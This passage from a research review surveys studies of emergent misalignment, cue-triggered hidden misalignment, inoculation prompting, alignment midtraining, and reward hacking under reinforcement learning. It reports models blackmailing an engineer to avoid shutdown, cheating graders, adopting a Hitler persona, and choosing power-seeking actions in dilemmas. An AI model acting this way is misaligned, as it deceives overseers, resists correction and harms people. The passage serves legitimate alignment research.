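In the interview with Qureshi, Evans describes the assistant as a character that the model plays, and says fine-tuning changes how the model represents that character. People who are malicious in many ways are common in the pretraining text, but someone who sabotages Python code and is scrupulously ethical about everything else would be very odd. The broadly malicious character therefore starts out more probable, and a few thousand examples of bad code don't rule it out. Evans doesn't consider this a full explanation, since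 networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This may contribute, but it can't be the whole cause, because OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in models that never had safety training.

### A result that both sides can cite

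The broad change can be simple inside the model. Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the difference was a direction described by 5,120 numbers. Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model's activations restored good behaviour.

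The direction was almost the same whether the model had been fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, with cosine similarities above 0.8. This cannot be chance, because two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.014. A single direction was also enough to realign models fine-tuned on different subjects. The directions could still differ, since up to 36% of the squared length of one could come from a component perpendicular to the other.

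Other work also suggests that fine-tuning uses existing structure. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI researchers separated activations into component features and looked for the one that weakened most in misaligned models. It was normally active at the start of the assistant's replies and on instructional web pages. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every model they tested. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found that the way models arrange their representations of personality traits, such as malice and sycophancy, hardly differed between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes, so fine-tuning seems to have shifted the model's position within an existing arrangement.

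These results support the view that trainers can steer what a network learns, since a few thousand examples changed a disposition and a sentence explaining why the user wanted insecure code could prevent the change. They also support the view that the overall data determine the result, since very different examples produced nearly the same change, and training restored it after the researchers had forced another outcome. The small dataset determined whether the disposition changed, but the new disposition came largely from structure learned in pretraining.

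Comparing directions number by number makes sense only between models with a common starting point, so these results show only that separate fine-tunes of one pretrained model converge. Another pretraining run might not have put code, medicine and Nazism along the same direction. Soligo and colleagues did no pretraining experiments and leave open why models develop such an efficient representation of general misalignment. A trainer who could change that structure during pretraining might make later fine-tuning much more specific.

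### Keeping the damage contained

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need a defence that works without knowing in advance what each customer's data will do. It should prevent the broad effect without stopping the model from learning the task. Kaczér and colleagues compared several candidate defences on the four datasets mentioned above. The table shows their average results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

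| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers within the subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty on departing from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Adding 5% random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
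| Adding 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

A perfectly specific defence would bring the first column to zero and leave the second unchanged. Harmful answers within the subject are not desirable, but here they show whether the model can still learn the task in its data. Each figure combines single runs, so small differences mean little.

The penalty resembles the one Soligo and colleagues used, but it applies to the fine-tuning examples themselves, so it hinders learning the task as well as its side effects. On algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while models trained with the penalty stayed at 1% or less. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew.

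In steering during training, the trainer finds a direction for a trait such as "evil", much as Soligo and colleagues did, and adds it to the model's activations. The model can then produce the harmful answers without shifting its own weights towards the trait, and the trainer removes the added direction afterwards. This gave the lowest rate of general misalignment, but it interfered badly with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With weak steering the accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%.

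Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results from adding good examples when they selected answers to which an aligned model assigned high probability and misaligned models assigned low probability. If the aligned model's loss on an answer is 1.0 and the misaligned models' average is 1.5, the answer scores (1.5 − 1.0)/1.0 = 0.5. They kept the highest-scoring answers but left out refusals, which made the model less coherent. The method requires some misaligned models for comparison, just as Wang and Murfet needed bracket networks of both kinds to choose between them. It is more practical because the misaligned models didn't have to be trained on the same subject.

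It is unclear why this succeeded when mixing failed in Soligo and colleagues' work. The models, harmful examples and good examples all differed. The tests may also have missed part of the remaining misalignment.

### Naming the unwanted behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* changes only the instructions that accompany the training examples. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but didn't use all capitals.

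The same approach worked against emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded each training example, GPT-4.1 learned the narrow behaviour but showed far less general misalignment, whether the examples showed insecure code, cheating on tasks or odd aesthetic tastes.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the unwanted trait unsurprising, which leaves little pressure to change the model as a whole. The gradient that raises a token's probability *p* is proportional to 1 − *p*. If an instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.9 before any training, that factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the trainer causes it deliberately.

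Their controls support this explanation. Replacing the instruction with a meaningless string of characters did not help, and neither did using a similar instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and another called Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on this knowledge worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

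### Misalignment that waits for a cue

However, the model may learn to connect the trait with the instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took fine-tuned models that looked aligned on the usual questions and tested them on prompts with added details resembling those in the training data.

| Model and training | Usual prompts | Prompts with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
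| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.4% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% | Mention of teaching material |

They also trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The harmless recipes taught GPT-4o to limit its harmful answers to prompts related to fish. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were.

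Inoculation could also leave a strong association between the inoculation prompt and the unwanted behavior. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the facts about Hitler without inoculation called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts formatted like the training questions. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs when no instruction was present, but the rate was almost 100% when the instruction was restored. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model call itself Hitler again. A different inoculation prompt left a much weaker association, and the results varied greatly between seeds.

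These remedies still help somewhat. After 10,000 good conversations, few misaligned answers remained even with the cue. Training a model on answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt also helped. In one experiment, a model trained this way gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the original instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers.

### A quarantine made from a new word

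Ordinary words in an inoculation prompt overlap in meaning with the words in other prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this overlap by giving a 120-billion-parameter model a new "quarantine" token. They taught the model the token's meaning during midtraining, using about 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behaved badly for research purposes in the quarantine context and well everywhere else.

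The team then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in every system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). When they tested it without the token, 21% of its answers on those subjects were misaligned, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not the documents. Across broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless traits in the same data, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose, still carried over to ordinary prompts.

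The token's meaning seems to explain only part of the effect. Documents in which the token made an AI talk constantly about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misalignment, though by less. This suggests that any special context helps somewhat, perhaps because the model learns to associate the bad advice with an unusual prompt.

The change also spread to prompts without the special token. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised misalignment on the trained subjects from 21% to 51%. "Sandbox mode" raised it to 38%, and "simulation mode" to 43%. None of these prompts had such an effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice.

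The method was also hard to tune. It did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and had mixed results at 550 billion parameters. Training the 120-billion-parameter model on 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million made it more misaligned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with so many examples of bad behaviour, the model may have learned the behaviour better than the condition attached to it.

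Ordinary inoculation prompting did as well as the token on the broad tests and better on the trained subjects. The token did better only in one reinforcement-learning experiment, where a model rewarded for dangerous advice stayed almost entirely aligned outside quarantine in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the model was also rewarded for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better, and the quarantined model became more misaligned whenever a question included such instructions.

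A few hundred million tokens of midtraining can thus influence how later fine-tuning generalises, though limiting that influence to a precise target is much harder. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical fine-tuning could produce different values depending on which documents the model had been trained on beforehand.

### When toxic data makes a model easier to clean up

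Side effects can also be useful. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that adding toxic text to pretraining made toxicity easier to remove later. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts.

They had a geometric reason to expect this. A network often has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. They define the *entanglement* of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

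*E<sub>i</sub>* = max<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> |*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*|

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If *E* is 0.8, moving the activations one unit against toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along some other feature, which may have nothing to do with toxicity. In tiny transformers trained on artificial sequences, features that were rare in the data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. A language model that has seen little toxic text might therefore have no clean direction for it.

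The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one whose training data were 10% toxic. To reduce toxicity, the researchers shifted the models' activations along a toxicity direction as the models generated text. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary text shows how much the steering damaged the models.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
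|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before steering, training on toxic data made the model more toxic, as expected. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the model trained on clean data, at almost the same loss. Strong steering damaged the model trained on toxic data more, so comparing the two models at the same setting isn't quite fair. But weak steering of that model gave both lower toxicity and lower loss than strong steering of the clean one.

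The benefit extended beyond steering. Training the models on pairs of better and worse answers reduced toxicity to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10% toxic data. The difference was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, 39.3 against 37.6. Above 10% toxic data, steering became less effective again.

The evidence that better representations caused these effects is weaker. Simple classifiers detected toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, from the activations of a model trained with toxic data. Li, Chen and colleagues emphasized the few attention heads that had become especially good at detecting toxicity, because steering acts on those heads. They trained two seeds for each mixture and tested only one-billion-parameter models, so the best proportion of toxic data for a larger model could be quite different.

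This result complicates the case for filtering out text about bad behaviour. Filtering may make the pretrained model behave badly less often, but it may also remove what a later training stage needs to recognise and suppress that behaviour. A trainer can't tell which effect will matter more by testing the pretrained model alone.

### What specificity has to mean

In the linear network, a trainer could change one correlation and leave the others alone because the network represented them separately. People think of insecure code, bad medical advice and admiration for Hitler as separate things, but the fine-tuned models evidently did not represent them separately. Whether a change stays confined to its target therefore depends on how the network already groups behaviours. A trainer would need to know that grouping before choosing the data, or list what must stay the same and penalise changes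 to it, though the penalty would cover only what is on the list.

Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 22.3% of prompts that resemble its insecure-code examples, and to no others. If one prompt in 100 resembles those examples, a test of 800 random prompts has a 17% chance of finding no misaligned answers. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is 84%. Testers can do much better by including cues from the training data, but in a large training run they may not know which of the millions of examples were harmful.

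Soligo and colleagues scaled up the learned change, which can reveal a general tendency too weak to show in answers. Further training can reveal another kind of failure. Their narrow model passed every behavioural test while the penalty was in place, but became broadly misaligned when training continued without it. If a model still has several stages of training ahead, passing the tests after one stage is evidence only that the change has stayed confined to its target up to that point.

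## Do dispositions set by early data survive later training?

Pretraining uses far more text than any later stage, but it comes first, so a disposition learned there has to survive all the training that follows. It wouldn't survive in the two-layer linear network, which keeps only what its latest data support. Researchers have tested language models with text about AI in particular, which is common on the web and ranges from science fiction to research on deceptive models. The worry is *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model learns from this text how people expect AIs to behave, then behaves that way when a prompt casts it as an AI. In preliminary experiments, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) found that documents that discuss a model's tendency to cheat for reward, but don't demonstrate cheating, could strengthen or weaken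 that tendency.

### Changing only the text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of midtraining data. They varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of key terms to remove most discussion of AI, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two got ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

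The test consisted of 4,174 dilemmas, each with two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents based on 2,671 of these dilemmas, roughly 2,800 for each dilemma in each version, and none based on the other 1,503. They then gave all four models the same post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

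| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with related documents | Questions without | Questions with related documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, and most of that effect survived post-training. Before post-training, documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, and none on questions without related documents. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text (21% against 34%, where lower is better).

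### Why bad examples might have helped

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, just as toxic text in pretraining made toxicity easier to remove. They also added the documents at other points in training, which complicates this explanation. The next table gives the misalignment rates on questions with related documents, before and after post-training.

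| When the documents appeared | AIs behaving badly | AIs behaving well |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining (5.5 billion tokens) | 51% → 21% | 9% → 9% |
| Only in midtraining (about 500 million tokens) | 67% → 42% | 6% → 14% |
| Only in a short stage after midtraining (about 500 million tokens) | 74% → 43% | 1% → 9% |

When the bad examples came late, the post-trained model was worse than the ordinary one, as the self-fulfilling account predicts. If bad examples make later correction easier, they apparently have to come early or in large numbers.

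The 13-point gap might also partly reflect chance differences between pretraining runs, unrelated to the documents. The late-exposure models started from the same pretrained network as the ordinary model, but the model with bad examples throughout came from a separate pretraining run. That model's misalignment rate also fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad examples in its data had not changed, and Tice and colleagues couldn't explain why. They trained each model only once, so their margins of error cover different wordings of the prompt but not different seeds.

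### The same documents before reasoning training

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They took a pretrained model of that size and trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the documents about good behaviour, another on the same amount about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

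On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, especially on questions without related documents. All three also chose the aligned action far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models did.

Seven tests in a chat format did not show this order. On five, the models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly. The model trained on good documents did better in a scenario that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the untouched model on all seven.

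The three models' averages also did not differ significantly on the agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task with tools. These tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on coding problems that have no honest solution. The model trained on good documents did best on some of them and worst on another.

Tice and colleagues found that most of a large effect survived post-training, while OpenAI found that little survived outside the original test. The experiments differed in at least six ways: the tests, the models' awareness of being tested, model size, the number of documents, when they appeared, and what came afterwards.

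### How far the tests are from the documents

The two groups' results conflict less when compared on the same kind of test. On multiple-choice dilemmas about AI, both found a difference that survived later training. OpenAI's null results come from tests that Tice and colleagues did not run, because their own models were too weak to act as agents.

The original effect had already shown signs of being narrow. Tice and colleagues tried replacing their documents with stories about friendly AIs, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the characters an AI companion, but these worked much less well. They also fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Every model became broadly misaligned, so pretraining on many examples of well-behaved AIs evidently didn't protect against emergent misalignment, even though it had led one model to give good answers to dilemmas.

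However, documents can also affect behaviour they don't describe. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic intends Claude to have. They then tested the models in a fictional situation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. Differences between the documents and the test therefore can't be the whole explanation. Documents that explain why an AI should behave well may generalise further than documents that mainly show it choosing the right action, although Tice and colleagues' documents also gave some reasons.

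Awareness of being tested could account for part of OpenAI's result. A model trained on thousands of scenarios about AI misconduct may behave well because it recognises a staged temptation. Good and bad documents would both train it to recognise such scenarios, which fits the finding that both kinds helped on some chat tests. OpenAI lists this as a possibility, along with the related idea that the documents made alignment more prominent in the model's responses. Neither explains why the two kinds of document had opposite effects on the multiple-choice questions. Test awareness could also have affected the blackmail result. Kutasov and colleagues used models that Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the scenario, so the models couldn't have memorised it, but they might still have recognised it as a test.

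### Size, dose and timing

A larger model trained on more text might need more documents before its behaviour changes. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, about 500 million tokens at the end of training had been enough to lower the misalignment rate to 1% before post-training and 9% after it.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied model size, up to 110 billion parameters, and the amount of midtraining data, up to a billion tokens. The midtraining documents described an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who minimise cost. Midtraining changed the behaviour of the larger models, so size alone doesn't make the documents ineffective. But changing a small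 part of the later fine-tuning data usually had a larger effect than a large change in the number of documents. Model size had no simple effect on how well O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine token worked.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, good examples in a short final stage led to the same 9% after post-training as ten times as many spread throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a clear advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, each responding to the text as an assistant with a written set of values would. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining and another only at the end, and both then had identical post-training.

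The early model followed the written values more closely and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, it did better by about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Late insertion worked as well or slightly better for making models refuse harmful requests disguised by common tricks.

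These findings might be compatible. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around the test questions, so late exposure could be enough. The comments used by Minder and colleagues covered all kinds of web text, and their dilemmas tested whether the values would carry over to untargeted situations. Broad values may need early and varied exposure that behaviour close to the documents does not. This is a guess from two sets of small models, and Minder and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave to fixed options, not what the models did when acting freely.

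If the guess is right, it helps explain OpenAI's result, since OpenAI inserted its documents late and looked for effects far from them.

### What the later training teaches

In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the advantage from early exposure on the moral dilemmas depended on post-training answers that matched the character the model had seen in pretraining. Most of the advantage disappeared when they used the original answers from public datasets instead. Tice and colleagues' post-training also included many safety examples, although these dealt mainly with harmful requests and not with AIs seeking power. OpenAI's post-training had no safety examples, so it did not encourage the model to apply what it had learned about well-behaved AIs.

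Kutasov and colleagues tested whether dispositions persist through reinforcement learning that rewards harmless behaviour. They used four versions of a small, Haiku-class Anthropic model, three of them trained on the constitution documents. Those three began with better scores and kept their lead throughout. But the version without the documents also improved, so the reinforcement learning pushed every model in the same direction as the documents had. A disposition that survives such training could still be lost in training that neither rewards nor penalises it.

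Baines and colleagues used their fictional dispatcher to test what happens when later data are ambiguous. They midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about either the charter or cost, then fine-tuned each version on 8,192 assignments in which, as with the red squares and blue circles, both motives led to the same choice. When the motives led to different choices, the model midtrained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one midtrained on cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

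Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%. In the opposite case, the rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. About 45,000 tokens of fine-tuning outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining.

A rough calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose one treats 90% as odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter rule, and 13% as odds of 6.7 to 1 against it. The examples then changed the odds by a factor of about 60. Spread over 164 examples, each needs to contribute a factor of only

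60<sup>1/164</sup> ≈ 1.025

so each example has to be just 2.5% more likely under the cost rule than under the charter rule. A model that consistently followed the charter would find these examples far more unlikely than that. The calculation treats the rate of choices as the odds between two rules, which needn't be how the network works. It does illustrate how early documents can decide between rules that fit the later data equally well, and still count for very little once the later data favour one of them. The 500 or so sentences that shifted the grammar rule in Qin and colleagues' networks had a similar advantage.

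The models' statements did not change with their behaviour. After the 2% change, the model with charter documents could still recite the charter and said it preferred following rules to making money, about as often as before. Answers to questions about values may therefore reflect an effect of early data that no longer guides the model's choices. This is a reason to be careful with multiple-choice dilemmas, where OpenAI found the clearest surviving difference.

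Early documents can also influence a model's behavior in situations that later training doesn't cover. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but none required two of its seven clauses. The largest model followed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had been midtrained on charter documents and 19% if it had seen none. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the difference was smaller, 37% against 26%. Both differences shrank when the midtraining documents described the two clauses without giving worked examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken behavior that its examples leave out. In a separate test with an invented version of the programming language Python, models became less likely to use the rules missing from the fine-tuning examples as fine-tuning went on.

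The training method matters as well as the examples. Using a different model, Baines and colleagues trained on ambiguous assignments with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points under supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 under reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Under reinforcement learning with written reasoning, midtraining gave the model a moderate initial advantage that shrank slightly over 256 steps. The model often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The reward had not favoured the cheaper crew, so early documents can lose their influence even when later training doesn't oppose them. Most of these results come from one seed per condition, in two invented settings.

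### Do models drift back?

If pretraining has a more lasting effect than later stages, a model might return to its pretrained behaviour when it is trained further on something else. Tice and colleagues call this *alignment elasticity* and credit the finding to Ji and colleagues (2025), who reported that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is much more robust. According to Tice and colleagues, the evidence from Ji and colleagues also suggests that the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour grows with model size and the amount of data.

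Tice and colleagues looked for the effect in their own models by training the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of Python problems and multiple-choice questions unrelated to alignment. If the models were elastic, the one trained on ordinary text should have drifted from 34% back towards 45%, but all the models stayed near their post-training levels. A preliminary version of the study had reported clear drift after about 120 million tokens, but the pattern disappeared in the longer test, which is a reason to be cautious about trends drawn from single runs.

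Minder and colleagues got a different result when they continued training on 60,000 chemistry examples. All their models became worse at following the written values, but those with early exposure still followed them better than the others. Every model also became much less resistant to harmful requests, and the success rate of one set of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely restored both the models' adherence to the values and their resistance to harmful requests.

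In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that a model's trained attitudes to animals faded much faster. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either about 2,500 documents associating AI assistants with compassion for animals or a similar number of question-and-answer pairs with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both versions on ordinary instructions and scored their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

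| Ordinary examples seen afterwards | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The version trained on documents lost most of its advantage in the first 2,500 examples of later training, when its score fell by nearly 29 points. After that, both scores rose, and the gap closed because the other version's score rose faster. Some of what the test measures may be skill at answering questions, which ordinary instruction data improves. The initial comparison is also uneven, because the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer pairs only 0.19 million.

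Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. But supervised fine-tuning also sharply reduced compassion in their experiment that started from a model without instruction training. The amount of data is at least as plausible an explanation, since Tice and colleagues used about a hundred times as many tokens even in their late-exposure runs. On Ji and colleagues' account, behaviour learned from a few million tokens added to a finished model would not count as pretrained, so one would expect later training to remove it.

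Even without further training, models can also fall back on pretrained behaviour in situations that post-training never covered. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, so when the models acted as agents in a dramatic story, they behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. In a related scenario, a model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. So early data could matter a great deal even if its effects don't show in ordinary conversations and further training never makes a model return to its earlier behaviour.

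### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No one has yet varied the documents, their timing and the later training in one experiment. Researchers could do this by pretraining models on four kinds of added text: AIs behaving well, AIs behaving badly, discussion of AI safety in which no AI makes a choice, and unrelated material. For each of the first three kinds, one model would get the text throughout pretraining and another would get the same number of tokens at the end. Copies of every model would then go through supervised fine-tuning with safety examples, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, or reinforcement learning that also rewarded harmless behaviour. Researchers would give every copy the same multiple-choice, chat and agentic tests before this later training and at intervals during it.

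| Explanation for the conflict | What the experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The tests are too far from the documents | Good and bad documents make no difference on agentic tests, even before later training |
| Reinforcement learning on capabilities overrides the disposition | A difference on agentic tests exists beforehand and shrinks during that training |
| Later training has to reinforce the disposition | The difference lasts only where later training includes safety examples or rewards |
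| The documents came too late | The same documents have a lasting effect only when spread throughout pretraining |
| There were too few documents, or the model was too large for the dose | The lasting effect grows with the number of tokens, and larger models need more |
| The models recognise the tests | Good, bad and neutral text about AI safety all beat unrelated text, but not in situations that models can't tell from real use |

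The last two rows need additional runs with different doses and model sizes, and tests built from real use. Every condition needs several seeds. With three seeds, the four kinds of text require twelve full pretraining runs, since the late versions can branch off from the runs with unrelated text. Tice and colleagues estimate that one of their models cost about $35,000, so twelve would cost around $420,000. But models of that size can't perform the agentic tests, and pretraining larger ones would cost much more. It would be cheaper to start by adding the documents to a public pretrained model that is large enough to use tools, then varying only the later training. That wouldn't settle whether timing matters, but it would show whether OpenAI's result depended on reinforcement learning, on the absence of safety training, or on neither.

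## Does reinforcement learning push different models to the same disposition?

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples. It writes several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Many developers use *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic check, such as running code against its tests.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally, so initial differences between models could survive or even grow. But developers reward much the same things, mainly correct answers and working code, which could lead different models to the same habits. The habit that worries safety researchers most is *reward-seeking*, choosing actions by reasoning about what the grader will reward. A reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour,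 but may not when the grader is absent or mistaken.

### Two behaviours with the same reward

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used a toy model in 2026 to show how a starting difference can grow. The toy model chooses among a few behaviours. Each behaviour *i* has a score θ<sub>*i*</sub>, and its probability *p<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to e<sup>θ<sub>*i*</sub></sup>. Training changes the scores according to

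dθ<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *p<sub>i</sub>*(*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R̄*)

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the behaviour's reward and *R̄* is the current average reward. The difference *R<sub>i</sub>* − *R̄* is the behaviour's *advantage*. The probability appears in the formula because a model gets feedback on a behaviour only when it tries it.

Suppose a model can complete a coding task in order to help the user (A) or in order to get a high score (B). Both always succeed and earn a reward of 1, while failing earns 0. At the start, the model does A 20% of the time, does B 10% of the time and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B have the same advantage of 0.7. But A's score rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and B's at only 0.07. Following the equation until the model almost always succeeds gives these figures:

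| Success rate | Share of A | Share of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 75.1% | 14.9% | 5.0 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 |

If B had started ahead, the success rate would have risen in the same way, and the model would have ended up working mostly for the score. Geodesic simulated a case like this, in which an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking led to the same actions in training and different ones elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two looked identical during training but generalised differently.

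Chance can also create the initial lead. Real training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled answers, so one behaviour may by luck come up more often in the first few steps. When Geodesic started two equally rewarded behaviours at the same probability, separate runs ended with different behaviours dominant. The outcomes varied more when each update was larger and used fewer samples.

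A difference in reward changes the long-run result. Geodesic considered a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but can cheat successfully on all of them. Suppose it starts by trying honestly 20% of the time and cheating 2% of the time. The average reward is 0.18, so the score for honest attempts rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124, while the score for cheating rises at only 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016, and honest work becomes dominant. But once the model works honestly 99% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. Honest work is now slightly worse than average, so its score falls at a rate of 0.002, while the score for cheating rises at the same rate.

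Cheating therefore becomes dominant eventually, but at this point it grows about sixty times more slowly than honest work did at the start, so a trainer who stops early enough would get an honest model. In this toy model, a starting difference lasts indefinitely only if the rewards are exactly tied. Similarly, simplicity matters in the Bayesian formula behind *Patterning* only when the losses are nearly tied. Unlike that formula, the toy model also describes the path to the end state, which matters because developers stop training at some point.

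### Many environments

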